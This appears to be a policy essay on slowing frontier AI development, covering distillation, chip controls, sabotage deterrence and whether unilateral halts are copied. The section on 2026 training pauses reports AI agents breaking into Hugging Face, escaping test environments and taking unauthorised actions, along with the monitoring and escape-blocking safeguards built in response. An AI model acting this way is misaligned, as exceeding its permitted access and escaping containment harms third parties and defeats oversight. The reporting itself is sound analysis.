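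Middle powers could also use some of the same assets to press the leaders to slow down. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* offers about $10 million for work on how middle powers can gain leverage, use it to make AI safer and help the great powers coordinate. It describes possible roles for them in the chip supply chain, as independent evaluators of AI systems and as neutral parties who could verify an agreement.

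A government would find it hard to seek both access to the newest models and restraint in developing them. It secures access by promising to keep supplying machines, data or customers as long as the models keep arriving, but to secure restraint it has to threaten to withhold these unless the developer stops making new models. A developer that hears both demands will reasonably doubt the threat, since the country would lose the models it had been trying to get.

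A middle power with a serious narrow-only policy could make the threat more credibly, because it depends less on frontier models. It would still suffer most of the harm from carrying out the threat, while the whole world shared any safety benefit. Each middle power is therefore tempted to leave the job to others, which is the main argument for acting as a group.

Several groups are proposing coalitions of middle powers. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues from earlier cyber crises that these countries are stronger together, and Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) urges Britain to help bring them together. A group of Canadian foreign-policy experts wants Canada and the EU to draw up a Middle Power Charter modelled on the 1941 Atlantic Charter. Tapscott's *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (2026) proposes adding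 shared technology and AI governance to that charter. These plans are mainly about independence and security, and only the Astralis call makes the safety of the leaders' own AI a central aim.

Such a coalition would be easy to divide. In the spring of 2026, Britain could test Mythos while EU officials were still asking for it, and organisations in France, Germany and India joined Glasswing in the same expansion. A country that wins allied treatment for itself has less reason to risk it for the others. The leaders could break up a coalition without threats, by offering its most important members early access.

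The EU has a tool that depends less on foreign goodwill. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had full powers to enforce the AI Act. Pisonero Hernández explains in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* that the Commission can demand access to models and legally compel developers to reduce the risks of their most advanced ones. Companies that want European customers have to take these powers seriously. But the Act covers only models on the European market, so a developer could avoid some demands by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe and using it at home. The law can therefore make the models Europeans rent safer without slowing the research behind them.

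Testing and verification look more promising than threats. The United States and China would each distrust an inspector from the other, but a country with no frontier developer has less to gain from stealing what it sees. The inspecting country would need skilled staff and secure facilities, which cost far less than a frontier model. Britain already has such staff at AISI, though it would have to persuade China that an American ally could be neutral.

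## How an actor that has stopped can slow the others

A leading developer that stops can slow its rivals more directly than middle powers can, because many of those rivals learn from it. A leading state can also keep advanced chips from its rivals or threaten to disable a project it considers too dangerous. Middle powers have to press the leaders from outside.

### What followers learn from a leader

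A follower can read a leader's papers, study its products, hire its former staff and train on its models' outputs. Once a leader has shown that a method works, followers will also put money into it that they wouldn't have risked before. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running barrier that other athletes soon broke once one had done it.

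Others can copy an AI advance quickly. Epoch AI reports that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. After OpenAI released o1, the first model that reasoned at length before answering, several competitors released similar models within months, some trained with several times less computation.

When a leader stops advancing, followers get no new demonstrations from it, but they keep its papers, and its former staff remember what worked. The loss to followers therefore starts small and grows as they use up what they have already learned.

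### How much followers gain from distillation

A developer that distils a rival's model sends it a large number of tasks and keeps only the useful answers. Answers that include the reasoning are especially valuable. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), a small open model scored under 1% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Training on questions and final answers raised its score to 3%, while training on reasoning written by leading American models raised it to 52–55%. Reasoning helped much less on MATH, a harder set, where the model scored 11% after training with final answers alone and 12–16% after training with reasoning.

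Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation lets a developer match a broad range of abilities with several times less computation, but doubts that this makes up for having a tenth of a competitor's computing power. Smaller student models also benefit less. When DeepSeek distilled its R1 model, which scored 72% on a PhD-level science exam, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

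In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

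In a September advisory, the American agencies that accused six Chinese companies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory also disputed DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training, which left out the cost of acquiring data through distillation.

Others think the agencies exaggerate. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026)). Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, estimates in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Moonshot and MiniMax could have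 collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, and he considers DeepSeek's share negligible. He thinks 150 to 400 billion tokens is enough to noticeably improve the later stages of training, but that distillation is not a crucial factor in what these companies can do.

The main technical reason to doubt larger estimates of how much distillation helps is that the best models now depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model must learn from its own attempts. Beren Millidge (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that distilled answers mostly give reinforcement learning a better starting point. DeepSeek trained one early reasoning model without them, though less efficiently, and Chinese companies could pay Chinese experts to write similar material. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but a count of exchanges doesn't measure how much a model improved, so Lambert's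 and Millidge's more modest estimates seem safer.

People also disagree about whether distillation is wrong. China's commerce ministry calls it a neutral technique that American companies also use, and has threatened countermeasures if Washington punishes Chinese companies for it (Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). American companies do use it. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that Elon Musk, asked in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, answered "Partly", and that Nvidia's Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models. Lambert would call the fake accounts and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning "abuse", and keep the word distillation for the ordinary technique. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, says he sympathizes with open-weight developers in China and elsewhere and finds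 it hard to take the label "distillation attackers" seriously.

Selling a model while preventing distillation is very hard. Anthropic found one reseller running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. According to Lawfare, the American export controls on Mythos and Fable probably would have stopped Chinese distillation, but only because they kept everyone from using the models. A developer that leaves general AI would get the same result, without having to catch anyone, if it withdrew its models instead of just halting training and continuing to sell them.

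### When the leader stops teaching

Suppose a leader advances by one unit a month and a follower is four units behind. The follower gains 0.6 units a month from its own research, and imitation closes a tenth of the remaining gap each month:

follower's monthly progress = 0.6 + 0.1 × gap.

When the follower is four units behind, imitation adds 0.4 units a month to its progress, so it advances one unit a month and the gap stays the same. If the leader halts but keeps its models on sale, the follower has less to copy as the gap shrinks. It catches up after about five months and then continues at 0.6 units a month. If the leader also withdraws its models and stops publishing, and the follower has nothing left to learn from older material, the follower's progress drops to 0.6 units a month immediately.

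The table shows the follower's position after a year, relative to the leader's level on the day the leader stopped. The last column assumes that the follower gains 0.9 units a month from its own research and 0.1 from imitation.

| What the leader does | Own research 0.6 | Own research 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps advancing | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Halts, with its models still on sale | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| Withdraws its models and stops publishing | 3.2 | 6.8 |
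| Leaves, but an equally capable leader carries on | 8.0 | 8.0 |

The agencies' view of distillation fits the middle column better, while Lambert's and Millidge's fit the last. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) gives some indirect evidence from public rankings. Developers improved more in the categories where they lagged, which could be because they copied rivals or because they worked harder on their weaknesses. But a stronger set of rival models did not predict stronger new models, which suggests that the leading models have only a weak effect on other developers' progress.

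If imitation does matter a lot, a leader's exit can delay dangerous AI by more than its lead. Most estimates of a gap measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this backward-looking gap from the forward-looking gap, which is the time the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. In the middle column, the backward-looking gap is four months, but a follower working alone needs almost seven months to catch up. Suppose the first dangerous system lies six units beyond the leader's present level. The leader would have built it in six months, while the follower alone takes almost 17, so the leader's exit delays it by nearly 11 months. If the follower's own research supplies 0.9 units a month, the delay is about five months.

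All of this fails if a second leader keeps selling and publishing. If the second leader is level with the first, the follower copies it instead and loses nothing. If the second leader is two units behind the first, the follower slows for a while, ends up two months behind where it would have been, and then moves as fast as before. Anthropic and OpenAI are about level, so neither could slow Chinese developers much by stopping alone. The United States could slow them by stopping all its developers, but only if no Chinese company became the new leader that the rest learned from. Chinese companies publish a lot and release many of their models' weights, so they would probably keep learning from each other.

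### Help that runs the other way

An exit also helps rivals, mainly by freeing staff and computing capacity that the leader no longer needs. How much this helps again depends on how far followers rely on imitation. In the table's middle column, a follower cut off from the leader's models would have to speed up its own research by two thirds to reach eight units after a year. In the last column, the required speedup is only 11%, which a few experienced hires and some cheaper computing might well provide.

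Losing access to a leader's models could also make a follower stronger in the long run. Interconnects reports the investor Kevin Xu's argument that Chinese companies that rely on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. If he is right, cutting them off would help the United States in the short term but produce a more capable competitor later. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, who had trained a model on answers from o1, similarly warned in 2024 that relying too heavily on distillation could stifle original work. A lasting narrow-only policy might force followers to change their methods, though a six-week halt hardly would.

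Epoch AI points out that leading companies also read the open literature and copy good ideas from followers. When one of them leaves general AI, it stops combining those ideas with its far greater computing power, which slows progress at the frontier a little more.

### Chip export controls

A state can slow a rival's own research as well as its copying. The United States requires a licence to export advanced AI chips to China, and it has extended this requirement to places where Chinese companies rent computing power. A rule announced on 16 November 2026 requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, except to data centres that American companies run there. It also requires foreign data centres that supply a lot of computing power to companies based in China to get a licence within 90 days or face restrictions (AsiaOne, *US to curb China's access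 to AI chips as Trump heads to Asia*, 2026).

Chinese developers are short of computing power. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI, which attributes the gap to both export controls and China's weaker chip industry. Lambert describes companies with more money than they can spend on chips, and this shortage is one reason they turn to distillation.

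The effect of the controls on Chinese models is much less certain. Epoch AI finds that the gap in training computation between the best American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically, while the gap in ability has stayed roughly constant. It roughly estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computation used to train o1. Nobody can observe how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips, and smuggling and foreign data centres have kept the controls from ever having their full effect. Anthropic argues that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls have failed, because large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips. That may be true, though Anthropic benefits commercially from the controls.

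Controls and a leader's exit would reinforce each other. If controls cut the follower's own research in the middle column from 0.6 to 0.4 units a month and the leader withdrew its models, the follower would be only 0.8 units past the leader's old level after a year.

The chip controls depend on the United States' hold over chip design and on allies that make the chipmaking machinery, and a narrow-only policy would leave both in place at first. The controls do not require the United States to build general AI. Keeping political support for them would be harder. Nvidia strongly opposed an earlier rule that limited chip sales worldwide. The Commerce Department said in early 2025 that it would not enforce that rule, but took until November 2026 to replace it. In the meantime, billions of dollars' worth of restricted Nvidia chips reached data centres that Chinese AI companies used.

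The new rule came out days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned over a relationship with an employee of a cloud company under scrutiny for possible chip diversion. The Commerce Department pointed out that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Asked about the split in his government between friendly and confrontational approaches to China, President Trump said "they both are acceptable". If the policy is this unsteady while American developers are racing and can lobby for it, it would probably be less steady once they had stopped. Narrow systems need far fewer chips, so Nvidia would lose many of its largest American customers and have a stronger reason to sell to Chinese ones.

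The official case for the controls would also have to change. American politicians defend them as a way to stay ahead, but a country that had given up general AI would have no lead to protect. It would have to justify them as protection against a dangerous technology, which was also its reason for stopping. This might persuade some people abroad who reject the current argument. When Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September, he also asked for tighter chip controls and action against distillation, and Chinese commentators took the package as an attempt to hold China back. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quotes the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua on American companies: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." A country that had really stopped could answer that criticism, though Beijing would still object to losing the chips.

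The controls can also lose their effect over time. Epoch AI thinks the gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, but is less sure after that, because China may learn to make enough good chips itself. That is long enough to support a halt of a year or two, but a lasting narrow-only policy would have to continue after the controls stopped working.

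### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a harsher form of pressure. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side dares to strike first. They argue that a state is in danger whenever a rival is building far more powerful AI than its own. If the rival keeps control of the system, it can dominate everyone else, and if it loses control, everyone's survival is at risk. The state would therefore rather disable the project than wait. A rival that expects this has less reason to try for dominance.

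A state doesn't need general AI to make such a threat. Giving up the race also makes its threat easier to believe, because it can no longer protect itself by winning. But the deterrence would no longer be mutual in the original sense, because the restrained state has no comparable project for its rival to disable. The rival would have to respond in some other way, perhaps with economic or military force. The threat would also weaken over time. Specialised systems and older models may fail against networks that a rival defends with newer general AI, as the results on AISI's Zero Energy network suggest.

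*Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to racing but raises several problems with it. Threatening a rival's AI projects could start a military conflict. If developers protected their projects well against cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Deterrence is also unlikely to stop AI progress permanently, although it might delay the most advanced systems. Mutual deterrence also slows a state's own AI as well as its rival's, which is a drawback for a state that wants to race but not for one that has already stopped.

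Gradual progress by a rival also makes it harder to threaten sabotage believably. A threat is believable only if carrying it out would be better than doing nothing. Suppose a rival's success would do 100 units of harm, sabotage would prevent it half the time, and the resulting conflict would do 5 units of harm. Sabotage is then worthwhile only if the project has more than a 10% chance of causing the larger harm. If the rival advances in small steps that each add one percentage point to that chance, there is no obvious moment to act. By the time the total passes 10%, the rival's better AI may have made sabotage less likely to succeed, which would raise the threshold. If sabotage worked only one time in four, for example, the threshold would be 20%.

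The state making the threat also has to know what the rival is doing. Training a commercial model uses the same chips and much of the same staff as a bid for dominance, so a state that mistakes one for the other could start a war. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the case for deterrence is strongest when there is substantial evidence that a catastrophe, or a rival's decisive advantage, is close. Judging that evidence requires people who understand the newest general models, and a state that no longer builds such models would have to work hard to keep those people.

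## Whether others follow a public halt

Chip controls and threats of sabotage constrain rivals that want to continue. A developer that stops publicly might also persuade some rivals to stop voluntarily, which could reduce risk far more than its own exit does. Supporters and critics of one-sided halts argued about this in late 2026. Earlier cases from AI laboratories and arms control help test their claims.

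### What a halt reveals

AI companies have warned about AI for years while building it. Outsiders have good reason to discount these warnings, which cost nothing and make the product sound impressive. A halt costs a lot of money, so a company that doesn't believe its own warnings has little reason to stop.

A halt is stronger evidence of a company's beliefs than a warning because it costs the company more, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose people think there is a 30% chance that a company's leaders privately believe the danger is severe. Leaders who believe this would issue a warning 90% of the time, and leaders who don't would issue one 60% of the time, for publicity. A warning would then raise people's estimate only to 39%. If leaders who believe the danger is severe would halt 20% of the time and those who don't would halt 2% of the time, a halt would raise the estimate from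 30% to 81%.

To persuade others, though, the halt has to involve a visible sacrifice. After Anthropic announced its six-week delay, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining some models and would spend the time on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another commenter thought that someone inside the company would expose a fake delay. If believers would announce a delay like this half the time and others 30% of the time, the announcement raises the estimated chance that the company is a believer from 30% to only 42%. Giving up general AI permanently is much harder to fake, so a lasting narrow-only policy would be a stronger signal than any short halt.

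Even a convincing halt shows only what the company believes, and its rivals may disagree. OpenAI's researchers can study models about as capable as Anthropic's, so they would learn little about the danger from Anthropic's decision. A halt would probably influence legislators and voters more, because they have less information of their own. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks it obvious that people who quit the major laboratories and raise the alarm help draw attention. A whole company would draw more, but the attention might not last. CA23 criticizes Anthropic's strategy but accepts that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy. A company that had left general AI would gradually lose that influence.

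A halt also takes away one of the rivals' excuses for hurrying. If Anthropic stopped, OpenAI could no longer cite Anthropic, but it could still cite Google, xAI and the Chinese companies. A national halt in the United States would do more, because it would remove Chinese developers' best excuse.

### Alexander's case for burning the lead

In *Against SURA*, Scott Alexander (2026) sorts the plans for surviving advanced AI into two groups. Plan A is a global pause, ideally lasting decades. Plan C is for a world where there is no global pause and the race continues. Alexander prefers Plan A. His earlier satire on Astral Codex Ten, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, depicts an opponent who keeps treating a proposal for a mutual pause as a proposal to stop alone.

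Under Plan C, the companies that take the danger seriously get as far ahead as they can. When their AI is close to superintelligence, they "burn the lead" by agreeing to pause among themselves for as long as they are jointly ahead of the next company. They spend that time on alignment research, then release a system they hope is safe just before the less careful companies catch up. Alexander wants the pause to come at the last moment so that researchers can use almost superintelligent AI. He calls the plan dangerous but finds it hard to think of a better one if a global pause fails.

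SURA, or "stop unilaterally and raise awareness", is Alexander's name for the view that the only ethical course is to stop at once, whatever others do. As he describes it, worried companies should stop even if they expect the race to continue without them, worried employees should resign even from alignment jobs, and worried countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if China does not. He objects that this gives up the chance to carry out Plan C for at most a tiny increase in the chance of Plan A. Mowshowitz reads him as also claiming that SURA makes a global pause less likely.

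In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics writer Nicholas Decker (2026) agrees with Alexander but sees the danger differently. Decker thinks companies can reduce the risk by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks dangerous, but they can do this only if they have a lead and some market power. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. He also sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years, which would mean that a halt in 2026 would waste the lead. Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent of the company.

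The plan's most obvious weakness is that the lead may be too short. CA23 expects Anthropic to have a lead of less than a month. Anthropic and OpenAI together are roughly two months ahead of Google, but they could use that time only if both stopped, just when continuing would be worth most to each. They would also have to guess how close their rivals were. If they were too optimistic by a few weeks, they would use up the whole lead and let a less careful company release its system first.

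### Mowshowitz and Buterin

Mowshowitz accepts Alexander's strongest point, that a global pause may well fail and that much of humanity's chance of survival would then depend on Plan C. But he argues that not every person or company has to work on both outcomes, even though the world as a whole should prepare for both. He grants that an extreme version of SURA could damage Plan C, but thinks a reasonable version would probably help it. He also argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

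Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* that it amounts to openly nationalist racing in a more thoughtful tone, because in both cases people who believe they are the good side rush to build a dangerous technology before the bad side can. Buterin's test is whether the world would be better if everyone behaved that way, and Plan C fails it because every laboratory can regard itself as the careful one. He draws on Alexander's older essays, which praised logical debate because, unlike violence, it favours whoever is right. Buterin argues that racing, like violence, works equally well for anybody.

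*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes a reply in which Alexander says he would much rather bargain. But when bargaining fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He would not ask Ukraine to stop fighting on the grounds that war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. Pace offers other comparisons. In one, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would kill everyone on Earth. One country secretly builds up its stockpile to seize power by threatening this, and a second does the same to get there first. Pace asks whether anyone should reward the second country.

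These comparisons differ in how dangerous the better side's own weapons are. Ukraine's army doesn't threaten to kill Ukrainians if it wins, whereas a careful company's superintelligence might kill everyone, including its builders. Pace's comparison is closer if the careful company's system would be almost as dangerous as its rival's, and Alexander's is closer if it would be much safer. Buterin's objection applies either way, because he thinks no company should trust its own judgement of how much safer its system would be.

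### A halt that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. Irving proposes a conditional halt, in which the developer resumes training if others carry on. During the halt it keeps its staff and income, so it could still return to Plan C.

A rough calculation shows how much being able to resume matters. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggests that Anthropic might see perhaps an 80% chance that things go well if it builds the most advanced AI quickly, but only 60% if somebody else does. If a global pause would give a 95% chance and has a 10% chance of happening, staying in the race gives an overall 81.5% chance of a good outcome. The table shows how likely a global pause would have to become for stopping to give the same chance.

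| What the company does | Chance of a good outcome if no global pause follows | Required chance of a global pause |
|---|---|---|
| Stops for good | 60% | 61% |
| Stops, then resumes after losing some ground | 78% | 21% |

A permanent exit would have to raise the chance of a global pause by 51 percentage points, which one company could hardly expect to do. A conditional halt would have to raise it by 11 points, which is still a lot but not absurd. These thresholds depend heavily on how much safer the careful company is. If its presence raised the chance of a good outcome only from 60% to 62%, a permanent exit would need to add only five points. If Mowshowitz is right that a sensible halt also improves the odds of Plan C, any increase in the chance of a pause would be enough.

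A lasting restriction to narrow AI belongs in the first row. It sends a stronger signal than Irving's halt but gives rivals less reason to stop. A developer that might resume can reward a rival for stopping by staying stopped itself, but one that has left general AI for good can't offer that reward because it will stay out whatever the rival does.

Irving himself argues that it is no easier to persuade a company to halt on condition that others follow than to persuade it to halt outright, because the company must promise to act on ambiguous evidence about its rivals, which companies rarely do. A company that halts unconditionally can define the halt by its existing teams and projects, but one that halts conditionally must also decide what would count as following.

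### What laboratories have copied

OpenAI tried a form of public restraint in February 2019. It announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version because it feared that people would use the full model for spam and fake news. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

Other developers partly followed. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish his own copy of GPT-2 but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The makers of Grover, a similar model, at first gave its largest version only to researchers who applied for it. But in August two graduate students from Brown University published a copy of the full GPT-2 that had cost about $50,000 in computing, and in September Salesforce released a slightly larger model. The restraint lasted nine months at most, and two students were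 able to undo it. OpenAI had also given up very little, since it continued its research and announced the much larger GPT-3 the next year.

In spring 2022, Anthropic trained the first version of Claude and used it for safety research instead of launching it. Google was also keeping its own chatbot from the public at the time. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic launched Claude the following March. Anthropic had not publicised its decision to hold Claude back, so rivals had no public halt to follow. If Google and Anthropic had announced what they were doing, OpenAI might have had to explain why it was going ahead, though this seems unlikely to have stopped the launch.

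Laboratories have been much quicker to copy written policies. In September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models above certain levels of danger until it had adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing alone. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to write their own frameworks and not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set.

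Signing such a promise required little sacrifice at the time. As the models approached the limits, companies made their promises more dependent on what competitors did. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, provided it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that this won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind's framework notes that its precautions protect society only if other developers take similar ones. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, argued that it made little sense for the company to stop while competitors raced ahead.

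This gives little reason to hope that one company's example will bind the others. Rivals copied Anthropic's policy while it required little of them, and Anthropic itself dropped the most demanding part before the policy had ever forced it into a long halt. If each company adopts a clause like OpenAI's, which lets it lower its safeguards after a rival does, the least careful company can lower the standard for all of them.

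The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 are weak evidence that companies follow a public halt, because each company was responding to its own problems. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (Reuters, 2026) reports that on 18 August OpenAI announced it was slowing development while it overhauled its research and training systems. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and tests suggested that its coming Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. Its Claude Mythos 5 model had taken unauthorised actions during a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) traces the pause to that incident and another in late July, before OpenAI had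 announced anything.

The two companies' safeguards were more alike than their pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour and stop the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. Both asked METR to review what had happened. Nolan describes them as competing to look more attentive to safety without slowing so much that customers leave. A public halt may therefore lead rivals to adopt good security practices even if they don't halt their own work.

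These pauses also show why Irving's problem of ambiguous evidence is serious. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, while smaller training runs continued. If Anthropic had promised to stay stopped only as long as OpenAI did, its managers could have argued for months over whether this counted as stopping. Kahn's (2026) *OpenAI pauses training a second time* reports that OpenAI's agents escaped from a secure test environment again a month later, despite a first round of security upgrades, and that the company paused training again.

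### What states have copied

Governments have a longer record of stopping first. The four cases in this table all concern weapons or weapons tests.

| Who stopped | Who followed | How soon | Who did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States gives up biological weapons, November 1969 | States that signed the Biological Weapons Convention | April 1972 | Soviet Union, which signed but cheated |
| Soviet Union suspends nuclear tests, August 1985 | No rival | – | United States |
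| United States withdraws most short-range nuclear weapons, September 1991 | Soviet Union | 8 days | – |
| United States ends destructive anti-satellite missile tests, April 2022 | Canada, then 35 other states by the end of 2023 | 3 weeks | Russia, China, India |

President Nixon's decision on biological weapons is the closest of these to a lasting narrow-only policy. The United States gave up an entire class of weapon without waiting for other countries to do the same, kept the related defensive research, and did not reverse the decision. It was willing to do this because it had nuclear weapons, expected little military benefit from biological ones, and didn't want poorer countries to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. General AI earns its developers billions of dollars, so giving it up would be a much larger sacrifice.

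The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its own programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax in Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Ken Alibek, one of its senior scientists, later said he had believed the Americans were still running a secret programme too. Nixon's halt to the American programme was real and permanent, but it failed to convince some of the people who most needed to believe it. The convention had no inspections that could have shown either side whether the other had stopped.

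A frontier AI project would be harder for a state to hide than a weapons laboratory inside a vaccine factory, because the data centres are enormous and use a lot of electricity. But outsiders can't easily see what a data centre is doing, and a country that stopped building general AI would still have many data centres from that work. Rivals might well suspect it of continuing in secret.

President George H. W. Bush's 1991 nuclear initiative drew the fastest response. He announced that the United States would withdraw its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons worldwide and take similar weapons off its ships, and he invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar steps eight days later, without a treaty. Bush's announcement came five weeks after a coup failed in Moscow, so both governments urgently wanted scattered Soviet warheads back under central control.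 Because each also kept thousands of long-range weapons, neither had to trust the other with its survival. An AI company that abandons general models has no comparable protection if its rivals continue. The arrangement between the two countries also had no inspections, and the United States later accused Russia of not completing all of its promised cuts.

Gorbachev had been less successful with nuclear tests. He suspended Soviet testing in August 1985 and repeatedly extended the suspension, hoping that the United States would join. This was almost exactly the kind of halt Irving describes. The Reagan administration kept testing because it wanted new weapons and doubted that it could detect Soviet cheating, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. The halt lasted about 18 months and did the Soviet Union no obvious lasting harm. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, a developer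 that stopped for 18 months would return to find that its rivals' models could handle tasks 32 times as long as when it stopped.

In 2022 the United States pledged not to destroy satellites in missile tests. Dozens of countries made the same pledge, but it changed very little. These tests leave debris that endangers every country's satellites. The United States owned more satellites than any other country and had not destroyed one with a missile since 2008, so stopping was in its own interest. Anyone with a good radar can detect a violation. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to 9 for a resolution calling on states to stop such tests. But only four countries had ever destroyed a satellite this way, and none of the other three made the pledge. An AI halt could easily attract followers in the same way, with pledges from dozens of governments that had no ability to build frontier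 models.

The rival that responded quickly to Bush already had its own reasons to act. If the same is true for AI, a halt is most likely to persuade other developers just after something in their own laboratories has frightened them.

### What the calls for pacing produced

In 2026, the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents prompted an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in which more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help create a way to slow development. Its signatories included Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Nolan reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it within hours. Some people in the industry credited the letter with that summer's training pauses, though the incidents alone could explain them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the world needs predictable and verifiable pacing instead of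 one-off decisions to slow down.

Amodei called for a slowdown in September, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI backed him. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of six American companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of controls and audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, and *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds external reviews.

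The accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) says the accord leaves open turning the commitments into law later. Gan points out that it has no penalties and doesn't address how fast companies may develop AI. So it does not meet the request for pacing, even though several people who made that request signed it.

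Better audits could still reduce risk, though by much less than a limit on speed would, judging by Gan's model. If every lab had to raise the share of its computation used for safety from 5% to 25% but kept racing, the chance of catastrophe in the model would fall from 75% to 54%. If the labs also coordinated their speed, it would fall to about 4%.

The accord also left China out. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump refused to cooperate despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping. American companies could therefore still cite competition with China, their most common reason for not stopping.

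In a November essay, Amodei moved from appeals to detailed proposals. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the main ones: compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, evaluators who work inside the companies with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to stop AI from rapidly improving itself. For the speed limit, Amodei suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He also used his essay to announce Anthropic's six-week delay, and said its main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. The delay was the year's first pause at either company that didn't follow an accident, so it is the best evidence so far of a company slowing down by choice.

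At about the same time, on 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards were adequate. Both companies now say they would accept a slower pace if it applied to everyone, which is closer to Alexander's mutual pause than anything they had offered before. But they disagree on what to measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Four days later, Kaplan replied for Anthropic that developers could easily game this measure, and that it misses much of what makes a model capable.

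## Persuading rivals with the results of specialised systems

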